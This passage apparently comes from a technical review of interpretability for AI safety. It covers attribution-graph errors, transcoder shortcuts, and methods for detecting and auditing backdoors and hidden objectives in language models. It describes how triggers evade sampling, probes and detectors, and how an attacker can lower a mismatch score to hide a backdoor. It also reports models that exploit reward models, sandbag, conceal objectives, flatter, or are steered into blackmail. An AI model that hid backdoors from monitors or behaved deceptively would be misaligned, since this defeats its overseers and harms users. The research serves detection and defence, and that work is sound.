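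Even the steps that a graph includes become less reliable across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more in later layers. A claim that one feature drives another in the next layer is therefore more reliable than a claim about a chain that runs through the whole model.

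### Features near the cutoff

An attribution graph contains the features that were active before an intervention, but the intervention can change which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this problem in Top-K SAEs, where only the K features with the largest activations stay active on each token.

Suppose K is 2, and ablating a feature in one layer lowers the score of feature Y in the next layer by 0.05.

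| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Graph's prediction | Actual activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The graph predicts a small drop in Y, but Y falls below Z, which takes its place, so Y's activation drops to zero and Z's jumps to 0.50. The prediction's error is 0.95 times the size of the true change, hardly better than the ratio of 1 from predicting no change.

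In five pairs of public SAEs for small language models, ablating one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Li corrected the graph by adding the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or inactive, and then selecting the top K again. For one pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

The corrected graph, however, predicted the model's answer less accurately than the ordinary one. Li put the predicted activations back into the model on a task that requires matching a verb to its subject. The error in the predicted change of the logit difference was 0.146 for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the corrected one, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

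The reason is the SAE's reconstruction error. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and an opposite change in the error cancels the excess. Li's test held the error fixed, so the excess remained. An attribution graph can therefore be wrong about which features respond to an intervention and still be the better guide to the output, at least on this task.

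The problem also depends on the SAE. For a pair of SAEs with no fixed number of active features, whose activations rise smoothly from zero, the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used have a threshold for each feature. A feature's activation also jumps when it crosses its threshold, but the feature doesn't have to displace another. Li didn't measure how often these jumps happen.

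### Transcoders that compute the answer differently

A transcoder stands in for an MLP's computation. It can predict the MLP's output correctly but arrive at it in a different way, which makes it wrong about how the model gets from input to output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, interpretability and preserving the model's behavior, but preserving behavior on ordinary text doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

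Olah (2025) demonstrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, using a model that returns the absolute value of each number in its input, so each output depends only on the matching input. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, plus one input with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, which recurred about 5% of the time.

A faithful transcoder needs three active features for the repeated input, one for each 1. A single feature that detects the whole input and produces the whole output incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and the transcoder learned such a feature. The original model has no special response to this input, so an explanation based on that feature would be wrong.

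Changing the input exposes the error. Suppose the memorizing feature sums the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and, if the result is positive, adds it to each of the first three outputs. On 1, 1, 1 it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If the second number becomes 0, the real model gives 1, 0, 1, but this feature gives 0, 0, 0 because it wrongly makes every output depend on all three inputs. Olah largely removed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the original layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

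Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping a step. A forum post from February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, uses a two-layer model that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is 1 or −1.

1. The first layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the first of these is 1 and the second is 0. If $a = b$, both are 0.
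2. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If both pairs differ, the answer is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. Four features responded to the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and each wrote directly to the final output.

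A graph from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer. In the real model, the answer depends on the intermediate results, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps.

The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut, much as it explains absorption. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the penalty depends on the combined length, √2 or about 1.41. If a separate feature writes to each layer, the penalty depends on the sum of the two lengths, which is 2. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty whenever it reconstructs the outputs equally well.

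This is harder to show in large models, because nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software license, after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested pure memorization. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead. Suppressing them had a similar effect on a made-up license, which the model couldn't have memorized.

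This favors the per-layer account, since the features affect the real model and aren't specific to the license. But the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could still be right about this text. They also used transcoders from different sources, so the cross-layer design may not fully explain the contrast.

### Telling a wrong explanation from a surprising one

A surprising explanation isn't necessarily wrong. The heat maps that highlighted a source tag instead of a horse were correct, and researchers confirmed this by removing the tag. But guided backpropagation can produce a sensible-looking outline of a bird even from a network with random weights. A more useful test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the model.

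Changing the input is often the simplest test. To test an explanation in which a classifier relies on the caption, a researcher can change the caption and leave the picture alone. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the researcher could change the earlier "Aunt" to "Uncle" and see whether the model still predicts "Sally". Several small changes are better than one, because an explanation that works like a lookup table might match the model's output on the original input but not on similar inputs. An edit can also change more than the researcher intended, so it helps to include control edits that should have no effect.

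Ablation tests a claim about a particular feature, but it must be done in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the model it is supposed to explain. It therefore compares the influence predicted by the graph with the effect of each ablation in the original generator. Exact tests can also be fast. For 48 interventions at one position, Li needed 2.93 milliseconds to recompute the next layer exactly and 10.3 milliseconds to use the corrected graph.

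An explanation can be right even when ablation results don't match it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model has been trained on inputs or states changed in that way. Ablating a feature usually fails the second condition, so the result may describe a damaged model rather than the intact one. Replacing an activation with one from a similar prompt is usually a milder change than setting it to zero.

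Steering can test the same claim in the other direction. If a feature promotes "sell", adding it should raise the probability of "sell" on related prompts. As with the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the result may depend on the steering strength, and a positive result shows only that the feature can cause the behavior.

A second attribution method is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the same results in some of the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, so their agreement there adds little. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders have different training incentives, so a disagreement between them is more informative. If two methods disagree, the researcher can look for an intervention where they predict different results, then run it.

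Ablation can understate a component's effect when other parts of the network compensate for its removal. Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the logit of the answer, and a later head B adds nothing when A is present but adds 3 when A is removed. Ablating A then leaves the logit unchanged.

| Intervention | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0 |
| Ablate B | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | −3 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its original activation | −3 |

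An attribution of 3 to A would be correct, even though ablating A alone seems to refute it. Holding later components at their original activations reveals A's direct contribution, and ablating both heads reveals the backup. The second test requires a good guess about where the backup is. For example, when Li and Subramani ablated the neurons that recur across name-completion prompts, the model's accuracy didn't change. Those neurons may be unnecessary, or others may have taken over, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

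## Rare triggers and backdoors

To test an explanation by editing an input or ablating a feature, a researcher needs an input on which the behavior occurs. With a backdoor, only the attacker may have one, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A corpus-wide summary can miss the backdoor if the corpus doesn't contain the trigger, and single-input explanations can miss it if nobody picks an input that does.

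### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a trigger appears in one document per 10 million. If a researcher draws $N$ documents at random and the trigger has frequency $p$, the chance that none of them contains it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

For a sample of 1 million documents this is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%.

The same formula bounds the frequency when a search finds nothing. An empty search has a 5% chance of occurring when the frequency $p$ satisfies $e^{-pN} = 0.05$, so $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After zero sightings in $N$ documents, the researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the frequency is below about $3/N$.

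| Documents sampled | Chance of missing a trigger with frequency 1 in 10 million | 95% upper bound if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 3 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 37% | 3 in 10 million |
| 30 million | 5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 3 in 100 million |

If a search of 1 million documents finds no triggered ones, a service that handles a billion requests could still receive 3,000 triggered requests. The bound also assumes that the researcher would recognize a triggered document. If the researcher recognizes only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/N$, where $N$ is the number of documents searched.

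More seriously, the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, however rare it is on the web.

A backdoor trigger can work reliably even when it is rare in the training data. Gaperon, a family of open English–French language models, has two harmless backdoors that its developers added for researchers to study. One group of three Latin words makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the training data had 25,600 samples for each trigger among 2–4 trillion tokens, or one per 78–156 million tokens. The labeling procedure described earlier, which takes 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines, covers 3.2 million tokens. Even if those lines came from Gaperon's own training data, they would have about a 2–4% chance of including the French trigger.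 Yet in the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger worked on 98.9% of test texts and the German one on 98.3%.

Even when tests find no failures, researchers can sometimes forecast how often failures will occur across more queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful behavior. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This should work best when some of the tested queries come close to causing the failure. If only one exact phrase activates a backdoor, every other query may have a probability of practically zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

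### What averaging does to a trigger

Suppose a feature has an activation of 100 on documents that contain the trigger and zero on all others. If one document in 10 million contains the trigger, the feature's mean activation is 0.00001. A feature with an activation of 1 on one document in 1,000 and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.001, which is 100 times as high. A researcher who ranked features by their means would probably never look at the trigger feature.

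Average causal effects shrink in the same way. If ablating the feature changes the output on every triggered document and no others, it changes one output in 10 million. Averaging absolute values doesn't help, because the effects aren't canceling out. Clustering the explanations requires more than a handful of similar cases.

A list of top-activating examples is more useful here because it ranks documents by how strongly they activate the feature, however rare they are. A sample of 30 million documents would contain about three with the trigger, and these would rank first. If the feature also fires weakly on unrelated text, that text would fill the other 17 places in a list of 20. If a labeling model were given five of the 20 at random, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one contained the trigger.

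The list can therefore show what is lost in the mean, but only if the corpus contains the trigger and the SAE has a feature that responds to it. With 1 million documents, the most likely result is a list with no triggered examples.

### Explaining a prompt that lacks the trigger

A single-input explanation doesn't average across inputs, so it can't dilute the trigger's effect. But on a prompt without the trigger, the trigger feature is inactive, so its attribution is zero, an attribution graph omits it, and ablating it changes nothing. These results are correct because the feature played no part in that output. A researcher could collect thousands of such explanations without learning that the backdoor exists.

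Researchers can trace a trigger's effect through a model once they know the trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B Gaperon model. They damaged the trigger in a prompt, restored one part of the original activations at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French words came back.

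1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers.
3. The last layer's MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The researchers then did the reverse, damaging only the activation at the last position during a normal triggered run. Replacing it with the activation from a prompt that had common English words instead of the trigger removed about 95% of the effect at the layers they tested.

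A corpus-wide description of the same activations gave the opposite result. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer to tell ordinary French sentences from English ones. The probes identified ordinary French throughout the model, but in much of the middle and late layers they classified the triggered activations as English. A monitor looking for French in those layers would have missed the signal that led the model to write French.

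The paper proposes that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the one that normally separates the two languages. This is less certain than the causal result because, in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, different sentence pairs gave no consistent direction for French, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

The trigger was also broader than the planted phrase. Five of the six orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly broke the trigger, with only 12% of prompts favoring French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. An auditor might therefore find this backdoor with a phrase that never occurred in training, but would still need the right words.

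### Perfect detectors with almost no control

Damaging a whole position removes the backdoor but can also make the model produce nonsense. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something smaller to switch off. They trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. To find features specific to a trigger, they compared three sets of text:

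- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate something into the target language
- 100,000 documents from the models' training mixture, none containing the trigger

A feature that means "write in French" would fire on the translation requests as well as on the triggered prompts. Without those requests, it could easily be mistaken for a trigger feature.

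The researchers gave each feature an F1 score for separating triggered prompts from the rest, counting any activation above zero as firing. They then intervened on 100 prompts using up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE, ablating the selected features together on triggered prompts and steering with each feature separately on prompts without the trigger. A program identified the language of the model's output. Features with high F1 scores count as detectors, and those that pass either intervention test count as causal handles.

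These results come from three SAEs at layer 15 of the 8B model, one for each site. The rate before ablation already includes any effect of replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Switch rate before ablation | Switch rate after ablation | Switch rate with steering and no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
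| French | MLP | 1.000 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The attention features detected the trigger perfectly, but ablating them had almost no effect. In the residual stream, ablating the selected features lowered the French rate by 79 percentage points, and steering with one feature produced French in 89% of continuations. An auditor who looked only at detection scores would have no reason to prefer the residual stream.

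The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests why. By layer 15, the trigger signal is already in the residual stream at the last position, so an attention or MLP feature at that layer can respond to it without contributing anything that later layers depend on.

Even a detector with a perfect score could raise far more false alarms than true ones when triggers are rare. If it raised no false alarms on the 110,000 texts without a trigger, the $3/N$ rule puts an upper bound of 3 in 110,000 on its false-alarm rate. When only one document in 10 million contains the trigger, that bound still allows about 270 false alarms for every real trigger.

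The scores also don't show that a feature is specific to one trigger. In both the attention SAE and the residual-stream SAE in the table, the best French detector was also the best German detector. The French test couldn't reveal this because its comparison texts didn't include prompts with the German trigger. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had features that scored at least 0.8 for both triggers, while none of the 1B model's 10 eligible layers did.

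### Ablation, steering and the choice of SAE

Features may control a behavior in only one direction. Ablating the selected residual-stream features eliminated the German continuations, but steering with them never produced any. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because less than 1% of the training text was German. In this setup, the features are necessary for the switch to German, but none of them is enough to cause it.

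Features can also control a behavior they detect poorly, so a researcher who tests only good detectors would miss them. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no German feature had a detection score above 0.25, yet ablating one SAE's selected features lowered the German rate by 86 points.

The result for French steering also depends heavily on the SAE. The researchers trained four SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 with the same trigger-enriched data, and the best steering rates for each were 89%, 4%, 1% and 1%. In the last two, replacing the activation with its reconstruction already eliminated the French continuations, so there was nothing left to ablate. The researchers count an ablation only if the reconstruction keeps the switch rate at 50% or higher. The 89% result is good evidence that a feature with a strong causal effect exists, but an auditor who trained only one SAE could easily fail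 to find it.

The text used to train the SAE also matters. The SAEs in the table were trained on a mixture in which about 1% of examples had a trigger. When only about 0.02% had one, the median of the best French F1 scores at layer 15 fell from 1.00 to 0.32. Even 0.02% is 2,000 times a rate of one in 10 million.

### Attribution in the last layer

Antoun and colleagues also tested whether gradient times activation could identify the features that control the French switch. They computed each feature's contribution to the logits of French words minus those of English words, and called a candidate a "driver" if it ranked among the top 20 on at least half of 50 triggered prompts.

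In the last layer of the 8B model, all three candidates qualified as drivers, two of them by ranking in the top 20 on 92% of the prompts. But steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77%, though one would expect it to fall if they controlled the switch.

The researchers conclude that these features reflect a language choice the model has already made. The features' attributions may still be accurate, because an attribution measures the effect on the logits for one next token, while the ablation test checks the language of the whole continuation. Suppose French words lead English words by 5 logits and the three features contribute 1 of the 5. Removing the features leaves a lead of 4, so the model still writes French.

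A rank among the top 20 doesn't show whether a contribution is large enough to change the outcome. The top-20 cutoff also ruled out few candidates, since 105 of the 130 across both models' layers counted as drivers.

### When the auditor doesn't know the trigger

An auditor usually won't have thousands of triggered prompts. To approximate a blind audit, Antoun and colleagues trained further SAEs on text with the triggers removed. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs still contained good detectors, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. Steering looked even better, with one residual-stream feature producing French on 91% of prompts without the trigger and another producing German on 93%.

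However, reconstruction by the SAEs that gave these steering results removed most of the backdoor. When the reconstruction replaced the model's activation on triggered prompts, the French rate was only 16% and the German rate was zero, even with no features ablated. The SAEs had learned features that can make the model write in another language, but they didn't preserve the connection between the trigger and that language.

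This probably happens because training never rewarded the SAE for reconstructing the triggered state. The missing signal would then lie in the reconstruction error, much as the reason Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the scrambled malware request was hidden in the error nodes. An auditor who studied only the reconstructed model could wrongly conclude that the original had no backdoor.

The results at layer 26 are less clear. The best French detector scored only 0.17, but the reconstruction preserved the behavior, and ablation lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. Some features learned without the trigger must therefore affect the path from the trigger to the behavior.

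The audit was blind only during SAE training. The researchers used triggered prompts to choose the features and measure the effects of ablating them. A real auditor would have to notice the right feature without those prompts, and a feature that makes a bilingual model write French wouldn't look suspicious.

### Looking for mismatches with a second model

If ordinary text can't teach an SAE to represent the trigger, the resulting failure might itself be a clue. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use this idea with a second language model in place of an SAE. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and compute a mismatch score,

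$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

where $h_\ell$ is a model's residual stream at layer $\ell$ for the prompt's last token. The reference model has learned to imitate ordinary behavior but has had no chance to learn the hidden behavior, so a high score suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

Prompts similar to the trigger also get high scores. In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor that responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. From these two results, an auditor would have a good idea of what to try next.

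These near misses make sampling far easier. If the trigger appears in one document per 10 million but related text appears in one per 10,000, a sample of 30,000 documents has a 95% chance of including some related text. It would take a sample of 30 million to have the same chance of including the trigger itself.

The method worked to some degree on backdoors, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and political censorship, although the signal for censorship was weak. But Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the test easier than searching an arbitrary corpus. They don't expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters by using ordinary text, because no prompts are related to such a trigger. They caution that failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove that the model has none.

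An attacker could try to reduce the mismatch. When the researchers did this for the Harry Potter backdoor, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to between 9th and 86th, depending on the settings, and the backdoor became unreliable. In one case the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

### Comparing clean and backdoored models

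An auditor who has examples of other backdoors can look for what they have in common. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and to a backdoored version of it. For each SAE feature $i$, they computed the average change in activation over $N$ prompts $p_j$:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p_j) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p_j)\right]$$

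Since both models read the same words, a feature that responds only to the trigger's wording should hardly change between them. Averaging also doesn't dilute the effect, because every prompt contains a trigger.

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model made by Alibaba. Five features were among the ten with the largest changes for at least two of the backdoors. The researchers then steered with these five features in models with four other backdoors. Suppression is how much subtracting a feature reduced the backdoor's success rate, and induction is how often adding the feature produced the hidden behavior without a trigger.

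| Feature | Hidden behavior | Suppression | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33881 | Misclassifying sentiment | 96% | 76% |
| 3459 | Misclassifying sentiment | 0% | 89% |
| 25828 | Harmful advice for users in a certain country | 81% | 0% |
| 3459 | Harmful advice for users in a certain country | 14% | 78% |

Some shared features therefore control backdoors that weren't used to choose them, which is much stronger evidence than overlap alone. But the best feature for suppressing a behavior often isn't the best one for inducing it, as Antoun and colleagues also found with German. Transfer was weaker for a sentiment backdoor made by editing the weights directly, with at best 42% suppression and 30% induction.

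Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on feature activations from a single backdoor and used it to detect prompts that triggered other backdoors. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. This is useful evidence that the backdoors share a signal, but the classifier is far too inaccurate for monitoring rare triggers.

Discovering the features required triggered prompts from known backdoors and a clean copy of the model. The approach can therefore help an auditor search for backdoors that resemble known ones, but the researchers acknowledge that other backdoors may work differently.

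### Image shortcuts that nobody expects

Image classifiers raise the same problem when they rely on an irrelevant detail that no one has thought to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to train classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

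To confirm that a classifier relied on the detail, they added it to images that the classifier hadn't assigned to the associated class and measured how many switched to that class. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every detail and class.

They then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is close to zero for two random images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty classifier's gradient maps scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so someone who suspected the tag could find support in them. But the normal classifier's maps on tagged images scored 0.56 against the same ideal map, so they could suggest a reliance on the tag that didn't exist.

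On X-rays without the tag, gradient maps from the faulty and normal classifiers had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. The score alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because by their own rule of thumb it means the maps were only weakly similar. But a user with only one classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and couldn't tell which differences come from a shortcut.

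TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but performed poorly on the blur even then. When they compared only the scores for legitimate medical concepts, as an analyst who didn't suspect a shortcut would, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal classifiers.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

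| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty classifier.

The failure may lie partly in how people read explanations. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each of three artificial shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier to distinguish the two groups by their explanations and tested it on explanations from networks it hadn't seen.

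With heat maps, it was right 72–83% of the time, depending on the shortcut. It was right 84–90% of the time on pictures from the class associated with the shortcut that didn't contain the shortcut. Explanations of ordinary inputs can therefore contain traces of a hidden dependence that people don't notice. A shortcut that affects how a network recognizes a whole class probably leaves more of these traces than a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

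The second classifier had also learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut. The person reading its output doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, but someone must have known it to train those networks. Cardozo and colleagues show that the information is there, but not how to extract it when nobody has seen the shortcut before.

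## Which account can support which safety claim

How much evidence a safety claim needs depends on its logical form. An auditor who finds no backdoor can't conclude that the model has none, but the same evidence may support a weaker claim.

| Claim | Inputs it covers | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| X caused this output | One | An intervention on that input |
| The model usually does X for reason Y | Most inputs of a stated kind | A representative sample, with the spread |
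| The model can do X | At least one | One verified instance |
| The model never does X | Every possible input | More than either account provides |

### What each claim needs

A claim about the cause of one output needs an experiment on that output. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, explained a short animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error. Language models choose their words partly at random, so "caused" here means "made much more likely", and the researchers needed 30 responses instead of one to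 show this.

This experiment didn't require access to the model's activations. Showing that a particular feature caused the error would also require ablating that feature.

A claim about what a model usually does, and why, needs many single-input experiments on a representative sample of inputs. A feature's label or average activation can't replace them. Suppose a researcher samples 200 refusals at random and ablates a feature for dangerous chemicals in each, and 180 of the refusals disappear. The estimated share of refusals that ablation removes is 90%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or about 2 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the kind of request sampled, and the researcher should check whether the 20 exceptions have something in common, such as a language.

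One verified instance is enough to show that a model can do something, but only under the same conditions. Goel and colleagues steered Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, which shows that the steered model can blackmail someone. Showing that the ordinary model can do so would require a transcript of blackmail without steering.

Claims that a model never does something are the hardest to support. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias, but can't establish the absence of deception or hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective. They conclude that such claims need evidence from inside the model, but that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to provide it.

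Neither kind of explanation fills this gap, since both can miss a backdoor when the researchers don't have its trigger.

### One counterexample against many agreeing examples

A general rule can be refuted by a single counterexample but can't be proved by any number of agreeing examples. Suppose one researcher thinks a feature fires on every word beginning with S, and another thinks it misses one such word in 1,000. They test 1,000 randomly chosen S-words, and the feature fires on all of them. This result was certain under the first hypothesis and had a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, under the second, so it favors the first by only 2.7 to 1. If the feature then fails to fire on "short", the first hypothesis is false.

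An attribution of zero may come from a response that has leveled off, so a researcher should confirm an apparent counterexample with an intervention before giving up the rule.

A counterexample also disproves only a rule that allows no exceptions. "This feature fires on most words beginning with S" can still be true even though the feature fails on "short". But a rule that holds in most cases may not be enough for safety, because a model that behaves well on 99.9% of requests will still fail about 1,000 times in a million.

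### Searching for problems and explaining incidents

The best argument for corpus-wide features is that they can point to problems nobody has thought to test for. An SAE produces its features without anyone naming a problem first, and an unexpected label can suggest a new test. The labels don't have to be very accurate for this purpose, because the test will expose a false lead.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that interpretability tools do this often. They looked at four published cases in which researchers had used an activation verbalizer to explain strange behavior. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behavior alone. But four cases are very few, and in each one someone had already noticed the behavior. A search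 through features might be more useful for behavior that nobody has noticed.

Single-input tracing is better suited to investigating incidents. If an agent deletes a customer's files, investigators need to know why it did so in that conversation, and an average over thousands of other conversations may not include anything similar. They can test their explanation on the saved transcript, but they can't tell from that transcript alone how often the problem will recur. Editing the prompt may also reveal the cause with less work than tracing features. Tracing matters most, and its results are hardest to check, when no edit isolates the suspected cause, for example when investigators suspect that the model detected a test without revealing this in its output.

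Ronge and colleagues argue that, for safety, predicting and controlling a model's output should come before interpreting its features. They compare this to drug approval, where regulators require systematic evidence of a drug's benefits and side effects but not a complete account of how it affects every molecular pathway.

Their steering experiments show why they don't want to rely on labels. The unsteered Llama model named baseball as its favorite sport. Adding a feature labeled for tennis changed the answer to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at a strength of 2. Adding a feature labeled for pigeons and airborne topics changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger steering didn't produce a pigeon. These are selected examples, but someone who relied on the labels would have predicted some of these outputs wrongly.

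The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a language model may be able to recognize a safety test and act differently during it, which a drug can't do in a clinical trial. The quality of output tests also depends on the choice of inputs, and features might help with that choice. The three views are therefore partly compatible. A team could use features to decide what to test, output tests to estimate how often the model fails, and tracing to explain the failures. How much the features add is still disputed, and researchers have tried to measure it with audits.

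### Feature search in audits of planted behavior

In these audits, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and measure how often auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores responses during training, and asked four teams to find this hidden objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful teams inspected active SAE features. But inspecting features was one of several techniques, and Seth and Sankarapu note that the team that did worse had no access to the data. The audit therefore shows that feature search can help find a hidden objective, but not how much it helped in this case.

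Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each tool contributed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

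The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied document openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

In the most favorable example for SAEs, the hidden behavior was skepticism toward proposals to regulate AI. The features included AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, other tools did better on the same model:

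| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) | 14 |
| Varied prompts with the first words of the reply supplied | 15 |
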